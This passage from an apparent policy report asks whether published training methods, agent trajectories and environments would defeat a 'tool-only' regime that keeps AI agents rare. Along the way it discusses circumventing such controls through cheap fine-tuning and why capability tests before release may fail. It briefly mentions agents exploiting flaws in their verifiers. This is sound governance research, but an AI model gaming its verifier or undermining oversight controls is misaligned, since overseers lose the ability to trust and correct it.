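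The last row matters most for a tool-only regime because that model fixed more than half the bugs without any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after mid-training. Its developer could describe it as a base model, and a rule that treats base models as passive text predictors would allow it. The GLM recordings were essential to this result, but with them alone the 72-billion-parameter model reached only 47.1%.

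Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tried to recover how a program was written from its finished code alone. They gave a Qwen model about 300,000 repositories and had it invent a plausible history for each, in which a lead agent plans the project and assistants write one file at a time. For a small calculator, the lead decides that the arithmetic file must come first, and the assistant writing the main program reads that file before using it. The reasoning is invented, but the team replaced the simulated file contents with the real ones, so each history ends in the actual code. In one version, the team also rewrote steps of the reasoning and kept a rewrite only if it made the real code easier to predict.

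The gains were small. Llama-3-8B averaged 30.1 on a test of basic agent skills after training on these histories, and 29.0 after training on the same repositories as plain code. With the rewritten reasoning it scored 29.7, and it solved four more of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems than the model trained on plain code. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the model could complete a real repair. The pull-request documents look more useful so far, perhaps because they record changes programmers actually made, but the two projects used very different models and amounts of data.

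### Dependence on other models

Both projects started from other companies' weights and used other models to write their training text. Fully open models start from random weights, but they also rely on existing models in several ways.

Ai2 chose web pages with a classifier trained on examples of good text, including three collections of questions and answers that came largely from OpenAI's models, so the classifier partly selects pages that resemble a chatbot's answers. Hugging Face had Llama 3 grade several hundred thousand pages to train the classifier for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Ai2 also extracted the text of its PDFs with a version of Qwen it had fine-tuned, and used Google's Gemma 3 to find the PDFs that contained private information.

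Olmo 3 depends much more on other models in mid-training, where more than half of its 100-billion-token mixture is synthetic. Qwen models rewrote mathematics pages and code, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning traces. Olmo 3's post-training used reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and its tool-use training relied partly on recordings of GPT-5 using tools.

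In one experiment, Ettinger and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and instruction examples from an earlier mid-training mixture and kept its size the same. The average mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1 and the code score from 24.4 to 23.3. These drops understate how much the scores depend on synthetic data, because the synthetic mathematics and code stayed in the mixture.

A developer could replace much of this help with its own models. Ai2 used its previous-generation model, OLMo 2, to generate exercises on long documents. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes that model, which Ai2 also released with its full training data and code. DeepSeek's experiment with V3-Base showed that a strong base model can learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. But V3-Base cost about twice as much as the whole of Olmo 3 32B, and a small developer that refused all outside help would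 probably need to spend more on pretraining to get a base model strong enough to learn this way.

Borrowing from other models is therefore mainly a way to save money, and much of the saving would remain without those models because Ai2 has already published the text it generated with Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. If every downloadable model became unavailable, a group with a few million dollars could still use the saved files to train a model close to Olmo 3, including its reasoning and basic tool use. To build a strong software agent, the group would then have to rely on saved trajectories and its own reinforcement learning, and it would start from a weaker model than the ones outsiders can download today.

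## What published recipes leave out

A group that downloads everything Ai2 has released still has to get it running on its own machines, notice when a run is going wrong and work out why. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a method requires but its written description leaves out. A recipe that requires more tacit knowledge is less useful to an outsider who has only the files.

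### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, which already worked in American laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's work, recounts that nobody succeeded using written sources alone, and that every scientist who did succeed had learned something essential through personal contact. For example, an electrical lead at the top of the laser had to be short. Early builders didn't necessarily know this, but those who copied an existing laser copied its short lead too. The critique objects that a wire length nobody had noticed can hardly count as knowledge. Whether it counts makes little difference to someone copying a training recipe, since a faithful copy includes such details whether or not anyone understands them.

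Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could write down if they took the trouble. They may leave it out because they are keeping a secret or, as Collins points out in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, because they don't realise what the learner needs to hear. For instance, DeepSeek's first report on R1 didn't give the number of training questions of each type, but the expanded version did.

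Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Training a model takes little of that, but an engineer's ability to read a training curve is roughly similar. When the loss suddenly jumps, experienced engineers can often tell whether it will settle or the run will fail, even if they can't state a rule for it.

Collective tacit knowledge, like the rules of a language, belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable. In model training, the equivalent is knowing which benchmark gains other researchers will take seriously, or when a dataset is clean enough.

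Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but he sees no foreseeable way to do so for collective tacit knowledge. A regulator who relies on missing know-how to slow outsiders down should therefore worry most about relational knowledge, because one engineer's blog post can make it public.

### Bomb designs and working bombs

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge can hold back a dangerous technology concerns the atomic bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints a 1995 study he wrote with Graham Spinardi on whether public knowledge of a bomb's design is enough to build one.

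The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 expected the design work to be fairly easy. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought the theoretical problems needed three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. The first plans had room for 18 physicists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems were practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at every point at almost the same time.

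Countries that tried to build an atomic bomb after the United States had better information and still struggled. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took five years. Its engineers never found a way to cast the explosive parts to exactly the right shape, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and then needed several years to master it. Iraq bought specialised equipment from many Western companies, but by 1991 it had spent about fifteen years without producing a weapon. An Israeli air raid had set its programme back, and it also lacked skilled people.

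These delays overstate the importance of know-how, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who said that a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. Some interviewees may have stressed judgment because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, though those who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgment mattered.

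MacKenzie and Spinardi argue from this evidence that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be "uninvented". If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the skills might die out, and a later government would have to reinvent much of the work even if it had complete drawings. They acknowledge that later builders would know the task was possible, could learn related skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might find a simpler route to a crude bomb. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and governance.

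The main reply is that missing know-how delays a determined builder but doesn't stop them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls it a "show slower". For example, according to Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), many of Iran's uranium centrifuges destroyed themselves because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin unbalanced the rotors. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have worked.

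Designing an atomic bomb may not require much hidden knowledge either. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, set out to design one from unclassified sources. But they worked only on paper, so they never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium.

### Why software is easier to copy

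A bomb's drawings don't explain how to make the parts, but a computer runs a training program exactly as written. Anyone who downloads the code also gets the small details it depends on, including precautions whose purpose nobody remembers. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves note that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it.

The copy may still not run, as the research group found when it tried six public agent recipes. But an outsider can see missing tasks and software failures, and can often get around them.

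Learning from mistakes is also much easier in software than in weapons design. Weapons designers had few tests, and the explosion destroyed any instruments close to it. They considered a prediction of explosive power "pretty good" if the result came within 25% of it. An engineer training a model can record almost any quantity, save the weights regularly and go back to the last good copy. Mistakes at small scale also cost little, since a standard experiment in the OpenThoughts-Agent project costs about $320.

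Some faults appear only in long runs, however. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account of how its team trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes one. After about one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than it should have. The team traced the problem to a bug that gave chips holding different parts of the same layer the same random seed for setting their starting weights. The team fixed the bug and started again.

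At that run's average speed, training on a trillion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, which costs $50,000 at $2 an hour. Losing a trillion tokens of Olmo 3 32B's training would have cost about $355,000. Computing power was the largest barrier in Cottier's study of GPT-3, and these costs show that it also limits how many mistakes a builder can afford to learn from.

Skills can also become unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later it could buy a machine instead. Something similar has happened in model training. EleutherAI was held up because it lacked the kind of code that a small team can now download in minutes.

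These skills would probably survive under a tool-only regime. Engineers would still train language models for permitted uses, which involves cleaning data, running clusters and dealing with unstable training. Much of that experience carries over to agents, just as civilian reactor engineers learn things that a weapons program needs. Engineers would be most likely to lose knowledge specific to agents, such as how to build sandboxes and stop a model from exploiting flaws in its verifier.

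### What training reports omit

Training data is the biggest omission from reports on open-weight models. To reproduce it, an outsider would need to know the filters and proportions as well as the sources. Most of this is relational tacit knowledge, which companies could write down but keep secret, so a former employee or a change of policy could reveal it. Even then, an outsider might be unable to get some of the text.

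Reports also include little about failed experiments. The SmolLM3 team used about 161,000 GPU-hours on trial runs and debugging, compared with 276,000 on the main pretraining run. At $2 an hour, that work cost more than $320,000, yet it barely appears in the finished recipe. Other builders can save much of this money when a team publishes its failed experiments, as DeepSeek did.

A list of settings doesn't show the order in which a team chose them, or which ones depend on each other. For instance, a builder who cut Tmax's attempts per task from 32 to eight to save money might not connect that change with a training collapse 300 updates later. The SmolLM3 team avoided such confusion by starting from a design known to work and adopting a change only after tests showed that it helped.

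A published recipe can also easily leave out fixes made during a run. Meta published the logbook in which engineers recorded problems while training OPT-175B, its 2022 reproduction of GPT-3. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier copy of the weights, so the actual learning rate schedule was far more irregular than planned. Over two months, hardware faults also forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. A builder renting a well-run cluster today might avoid some of this, but a report that gives only the number of chips and days doesn't show how much work it took to keep the chips running.

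Published recipes leave out faults that their developers haven't found, and exact copies reproduce those faults. Anyone who copied Tmax's tasks in June 2026 also copied weak verifiers that Ai2 discovered only months later.

Even the final score can be hard to interpret. In 2023 Hugging Face found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% or about 49% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, depending on which program ran the test. The programs worded the questions differently and used different methods to determine which answer the model had chosen. A builder who doesn't know which program produced a reported score can spend weeks looking for a nonexistent fault in their own model.

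### Rebuilding forty papers

An AI agent can recover some of these omitted details. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present PaperRepro, an agent system they built that reads a machine-learning paper and writes the code for it. They also formalize Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

Let Φ be the set of decisions needed to write a paper's code, such as how to prepare the data or which loss function to use. R ⊢ φ means that a given agent can settle decision φ correctly with resources R. The resources grow in steps:

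| Resources | What the agent has | Kind of knowledge it can now recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R₀ | The paper | None that counts as tacit |
| R₁ | Also the papers it cites, with their code | Relational |
| R₂ | Also the errors, logs and scores from running its own attempt | Somatic |
| R₃ | Also the code and run records of many similar papers | Collective |

The paper's tacit knowledge is then

K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ},

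the decisions that the agent can't settle from the paper alone but can settle with everything in R₃. Suppose a paper doesn't say how its authors scaled their data. If the agent finds the answer in a cited paper's code, the missing detail was relational. If it has to try several methods and look at the results, the detail was somatic.

This definition makes the amount of tacit knowledge depend on the agent, so a better reader finds less of it in the same paper. It also excludes anything the agent can't recover even with R₃, such as a private dataset, which is the largest gap in reports on large models. The names only loosely match Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. Li and colleagues store what they call collective knowledge as written advice, so Collins would probably call much of it relational.

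They tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. For each paper they compared the score P of the official code with the score P̂ of the agent's code:

gap = |P − P̂| / max(P, P̂)

If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%. The best earlier system, AutoReproduce, averaged 34.7%, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, averaged 66%. All three used Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences came from how each system worked and what material it drew on.

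Removing parts of PaperRepro gives some idea of which help mattered most.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without detailed comparison with cited papers' code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running the code and correcting it | 49.6% | 52.3% |

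Running the code helped most, and outsiders can do that themselves whenever runs are cheap. Other people's published code also helped. In recommendation and time series, more than 70% of PaperRepro's first draft was code reused or adapted from cited papers. Withholding one paper's code therefore does little to stop others from rebuilding it if the code for related work is public.

The 10% figure probably makes the task look easier than it is, because PaperRepro was judged against the official result and kept revising its code until its score came close to that result or it ran out of attempts. But experts who examined the code gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 for completeness and for following the paper's method and settings, so it did more than match numbers.

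A more serious limit is that these papers described small experiments, which an agent can rerun many times. Nobody can repeat a two-month run on a thousand chips twenty times to correct mistakes. The papers also cited related work with public code, whereas the work most similar to a leading laboratory's report is mostly other companies' reports, which come with much less code and almost no data.

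### Can AI supply the missing know-how?

Li and colleagues also had PaperRepro write down lessons that recurred as it reproduced groups of similar papers. Its early notes for one group covered basic engineering, such as keeping data on the same device, and later ones gave advice on training and design. The notes also helped other models, even when a smaller open-weight Qwen model had written them and a stronger model used them. Once an agent has recorded a field's unwritten habits in a file, anyone can copy it.

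Recent models also show signs of the judgment that weapons designers said took years to acquire. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An outsider with such a model should need fewer trial runs to rediscover the dead ends that a report left out.

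Because the same coding agent ran every experiment, *TasteVal* doesn't measure whether a model can get unfamiliar training software working or keep a cluster running. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers more of the practical work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

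Models this capable can probably handle much of the debugging that a published recipe requires. But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and problems in a large training run often show no clear sign for days. SmolLM3's code ran for a trillion tokens without crashing, and the team found the bug only because the model's scores were disappointing. Neither study shows whether a model could manage a two-month run on a thousand chips, or recover a large model's data mixture from its technical report.

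AI help doesn't remove the need for data and computing power, and not every outsider can count on it. The owner of a closed model can refuse to let it help train a rival agent, although such requests look much like ordinary programming. No owner can block this use of an open-weight model, but open-weight models are some months behind closed ones. A tool-only regime would restrict new agents that could do this work, but people could keep using the open-weight agents they had already downloaded. A permitted tool that only answers questions could still explain an error message, read a training log or suggest a lower learning rate.

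## How much of a rebuilt agent comes from published material

Most outsiders start from a model that a company has already trained, so part of their agent's ability comes from that company's private work. The rest comes from public trajectories, environments, recipes and harnesses. Subtracting the starting model's score from the finished agent's gives an estimate of the public contribution, but the result depends heavily on the starting model. The same public material can add 34 points to one model and 5 to another.

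### The same trajectories on two sibling models

The cleanest comparison comes from Open-SWE-Traces, Nvidia's collection of bug-fixing attempts by two open-weight teacher models. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same part of the collection, about 100,000 attempts by Qwen3.5-122B. One version was a general assistant, and the other was Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba had already trained as a coding agent. The scores below are for SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands harness.

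| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General version | 22.0% | 56.0% | 34.0 |
| Coder version | 51.6% | 57.0% | 5.4 |
| Coder's lead | 29.6 | 1.0 | |

Before training on the public trajectories, the general model scored 22.0, and the Coder version, which had Alibaba's agent training, scored 29.6 points higher. The trajectories raised the general model's score by 34.0 points and cut the Coder version's lead to one point, or five bugs in 500. At least on this test, they replaced nearly all of Alibaba's agent training. The two kinds of training teach much the same thing, so their gains overlap. If the gains added up, the model that had both would have scored 85.6, but it scored 57.0.

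How much the collection adds therefore depends on what else outsiders can download. As long as Qwen3-Coder is freely available, the trajectories add about five points for someone who wants a coding agent of this size. If a tool-only regime prevented the release of agents like Qwen3-Coder but allowed general assistants, the same trajectories would add 34 points.

The Coder version kept a larger advantage on other tests. With the SWE-agent harness, it finished at 60.6%, against 53.2% for the general version. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, the scores were 34.3% and 32.2%. So public trajectories replaced most of the developer's agent training, but how much depends on the harness and the test.

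Both students also scored well below their teacher, which scores 72.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Students of the other teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, reached 51.8% and 55.8% in OpenHands, against the teacher's 80.2%. Both teachers are much larger than the students, so size may explain some of the gap. More data would probably close part of it. Another group trained the same general model on about 71,000 Python trajectories from 25,000 pull requests, and it scored 59.2% when Ahmad and colleagues tested it.

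The trajectories aren't independent of Alibaba's private work either. Alibaba also made the teacher, Qwen3.5-122B, so the general model may have picked up from it some of the agent training that its sibling received directly.

### One recipe on older and newer models

The starting model also affects how much a builder gains from a recipe. Ivison and colleagues applied Tmax, their reinforcement learning recipe for command-line agents, to five Qwen models and tested each one on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

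| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.9% | 5.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 15.5% | 24.6% | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.5% | 29.6% | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 43.6% | 43.9% | 0.3 |

Without any of the recipe's training, Qwen 3.5 9B scored three times as high as the older Qwen 3 8B did after all of it. Even the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, half the size of Qwen 3 8B, easily beat the trained older model. The comparison isn't exact, because the older model also needed a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning and worked under a tighter limit on text length.

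Most of the 28.5-point gain from the untrained Qwen 3 8B to the trained Qwen 3.5 9B came from Alibaba's newer weights, whether the builder switches models before or after training. The newer model accounts for 19.4 points (68%) if the builder switches first and then trains, and 23.2 points (81%) if the builder trains the old model first and then switches.

A model's starting score can understate how much it contributes to the rebuilt agent, as with Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal models. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, report that fine-tuning on recorded attempts raised Qwen3-32B from 3.4% to 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Subtracting the starting score would credit the published data with seven-eighths of the final score. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B started at almost the same level, 2.5% and 4.0%, and reached only 13.0% and 20.2%, so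 the largest model must have had abilities that its starting score didn't reflect. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the harness's format, which requires the model to send keystrokes inside a structured message. Ivison and colleagues found that small models often struggle with that harness.

The Tmax team also kept the starting model and training method fixed and changed only the tasks. Trained on other groups' datasets, Qwen 3.5 9B scored between 15.9% and 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 29.6% on Tmax's own tasks. One of the twelve datasets made the model worse. Endless Terminals, an older set, brought it to 28.4%, within the margin of error of the Tmax score. A builder with the same method but without the Tmax tasks could therefore have done about as well on this test. Doing so would have taken more computing, because Endless Terminals is so easy for the model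 that filling a batch with useful attempts sometimes took seven times the minimum number.

The harness can matter as much as the training. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% with OpenHands and 49.4% with the Tmax team's own harness, which is based on a public one. Training raised these scores to 42.7% and 65.6%. Switching the untrained model from OpenHands to the Tmax harness therefore added 20.4 points, more than the 13.7 points gained by training it and keeping OpenHands.

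### Agents with 32 billion parameters

Over a longer period, published methods and data have made a large difference even when the starting model stayed the same. Ahmad and colleagues list the SWE-bench Verified scores of twelve agents with 32 billion parameters that various groups built from Qwen models.

| Agent | Starting model | Harness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder | OpenHands | 20.6% |
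| R2E-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder | R2E-Gym | 34.4% |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder | OpenHands | 38.0% |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3 | OpenHands | 42.2% |
| SWE-Mirror | Qwen2.5-Coder | OpenHands (multilingual) | 52.2% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3 | OpenHands | 52.6% |
| SERA | Qwen3 | SWE-agent | 54.2% |
| daVinci-Dev | Qwen2.5 base model | SWE-agent | 56.1% |
| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder | R2E-Gym | 61.4% |
| SWE-Hero | Qwen2.5-Coder | OpenHands | 62.2% |
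| OpenSWE | Qwen2.5 base model | SWE-agent | 62.4% |
| KAT-Dev | Qwen3 | not given | 62.4% |

SWE-bench Verified no longer measures current agents well, so these scores are useful only for comparing agents within the series. Even within the series, a difference of a few points means little when the agents ran in different harnesses. The same paper lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at 73.1%, but the model scored 52.4% when Pi and colleagues ran the benchmark through their terminal harness.

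The most informative rows are SWE-Gym, Skywork-SWE and SWE-Hero, which share a starting model and the OpenHands harness. Their scores rose from 20.6% to 38.0% to 62.2% between December 2024 and April 2026. Because the starting weights were the same, the 41.6-point gain came from better training data and methods, and perhaps from updates to OpenHands. SWE-Hero used 300,000 trajectories recorded without running the code and 13,000 recorded while running it. A teacher model produced those trajectories, and better teachers probably account for part of the gain across the series.

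The newer Qwen3 gave builders no clear advantage in fixing bugs. OpenSWE matched the best Qwen3 agent even though it started from an older base model with no post-training. Tmax's results differed, perhaps because Qwen 3.5 improved command-line work much more than Qwen3 had improved bug fixing. So Alibaba's unpublished training matters a great deal for some skills, but large public collections can make up for its absence in others.

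Publication's effect on the overall gap between open-weight and closed models is even harder to isolate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. That lag also depends on the chips, staff and private data of Kimi's developer, and on which models the closed laboratories choose to release.

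### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

When reinforcement learning raises an agent's score, the model may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since 2025. Much of the argument depends on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

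Suppose a base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Within 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on A to 60% but lowers its rate on B to zero, because the model no longer uses the approach that sometimes worked. The average score on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%, while the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from about 96% to 50%.

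Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't explain the result, because on 24 of the 25 hardest arithmetic questions that the base model answered correctly, it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. Distillation, by contrast, let student models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

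*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggested that training mostly draws out existing ability. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with randomly assigned rewards, its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues traced the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which favours tokens that are already likely. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Random updates can therefore strengthen a model's existing habits. This model already tended to reason in the form of computer code, and it went from doing so in 65% of its answers to more than 90%.

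Others disputed the explanation and the size of the effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blamed contamination, meaning that test questions had been in Qwen2.5's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argued that neither contamination nor clipping fully explained the effect, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped a Llama model on some tasks even though it almost never reasoned in code. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu pointed out that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had reported scores for the untrained models that were lower than the official ones, which makes the gains from training look larger.

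*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used public checkpoints of OLMo 2 to study when a model becomes able to benefit from reinforcement learning. The arithmetic problems were newly generated, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Early in pretraining, reinforcement learning barely helped. Later it helped if the rewards were correct, and after mid-training had begun, some runs improved greatly even with random rewards.

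They call this property reachability. For a model with weights θ and a training budget B, it is

Reach_B(θ) = sup E[J(A(θ))],

where J is the score after training, E is the average over random variation between runs, and sup takes the best result over all permitted training procedures A that fit the budget. A starting score alone can't show this, as Nvidia's three Qwen3 models also suggest.

A small amount of mid-training changed how a model responded to training with random rewards. Mao and colleagues used the same sample answers and random rewards to train two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. With one set of answers, the best of 16 runs ended at 9.5% for the earlier checkpoint and 80.0% for the later one. The average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 points, so random rewards are a poor way to train a model. But anyone with the base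 weights and suitable text could afford the 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which by the usual formula for training cost would take less than 150 H100-hours, or about $300.

Other replies to Yue and colleagues show that, under the right conditions, training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that each model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning, for three rounds in total. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This supports the view that new ability has to come from outside the model, but about 60 problems with solutions were enough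 to supply it.

Task difficulty also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were slightly beyond the model's ability. Tmax's results look similar, with the largest gains for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models and almost none for the 27-billion one. But these results measure success on single attempts, so they don't show whether any model learned to solve tasks it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

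For agents, the evidence for added ability is stronger. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of tool calls the agent could make. Among tasks that required combining several tool calls, reinforcement learning expanded the set the agent could solve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found an expansion, mainly because the trained agents were better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. They weren't consistently better at choosing individual actions, and their advantage shrank or reversed when they were allowed fewer steps.

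A simple calculation shows how these findings can be consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each one, either by choosing well or by recovering from a mistake. It finishes about one attempt in 7,500, so its chance of success within 256 attempts is about 3%. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, the agent finishes 1.5% of attempts, and its chance within 256 rises to 98%. Training has then made a task that was practically out of reach achievable without teaching the agent any new kind of step.

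### What the answer means for control

If reinforcement learning only draws out existing ability, most of what an open-weight model can ever do becomes available when its developer releases the weights. Public environments would then make that ability easier and more reliable to use, and a regulator could estimate the risk before release by giving the model several hundred attempts at each dangerous task. If reinforcement learning adds ability, that test could miss what the model might do later, and each new set of public environments could make existing copies more capable. The research so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability on short problems, but tends to add ability on long tasks with tools.

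Drawing out ability that a model already has can also be dangerous. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts may be good enough for someone who can check results easily and retry without consequences. An agent that has to act on a live computer system may get only one attempt, so raising its success rate from 2% to 60% turns a useless agent into a usable one.

A tool-only regime would face this problem when deciding which general models qualify for Aguirre's exemption, which requires that they stay passive after modest modification. Two models with the same score today can score very differently after cheap training, as the OLMo checkpoints did. A regulator would therefore have to train each model on the best public material, test the result, and repeat the process as that material improved. Agents that outsiders built from the same Qwen2.5-Coder-32B weights went from fixing a fifth of the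 bugs to fixing more than three-fifths.

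## The argument that a tool-only regime must restrict publication

Controls on weights don't stop outsiders from improving the models they already have, and public methods and data have made those improvements large. This suggests that a regime meant to keep agents rare would have to restrict publication as well. The argument needs five premises:

1. A tool-only regime fails if outsiders can build general agents.
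2. Published methods, data and environments are enough for this, with the computing power outsiders can get.
3. Restricting publication would delay it by an amount that matters.
4. No less costly control would do as well.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

Therefore the regime must restrict publication.

Premise 3 alone would show that a restriction helps the regime. Showing that the regime *must* have one also requires premise 4, and premise 5 depends largely on how much a restriction would hinder alignment research. If outsiders will build general agents anyway, a restriction only delays the regime's failure. A two-year delay is very useful to a government that expects better safeguards by then, but of little use to one that wants to keep agents rare permanently.

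### MIRI's case for restricting research

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the fullest version of the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training and ban some AI research and its publication. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It is stricter than a tool-only regime about new general models, but more lenient about existing agents because it would let people keep using today's models.

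Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research" but consider it necessary. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms, so if only one is limited, progress can continue through the other. They cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning might need far less computing power.

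The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls for a halt. *Why a research ban*, from its website, adds that if consumer hardware could train powerful AI, controls "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly".

### Premise 1: which agents count as failure

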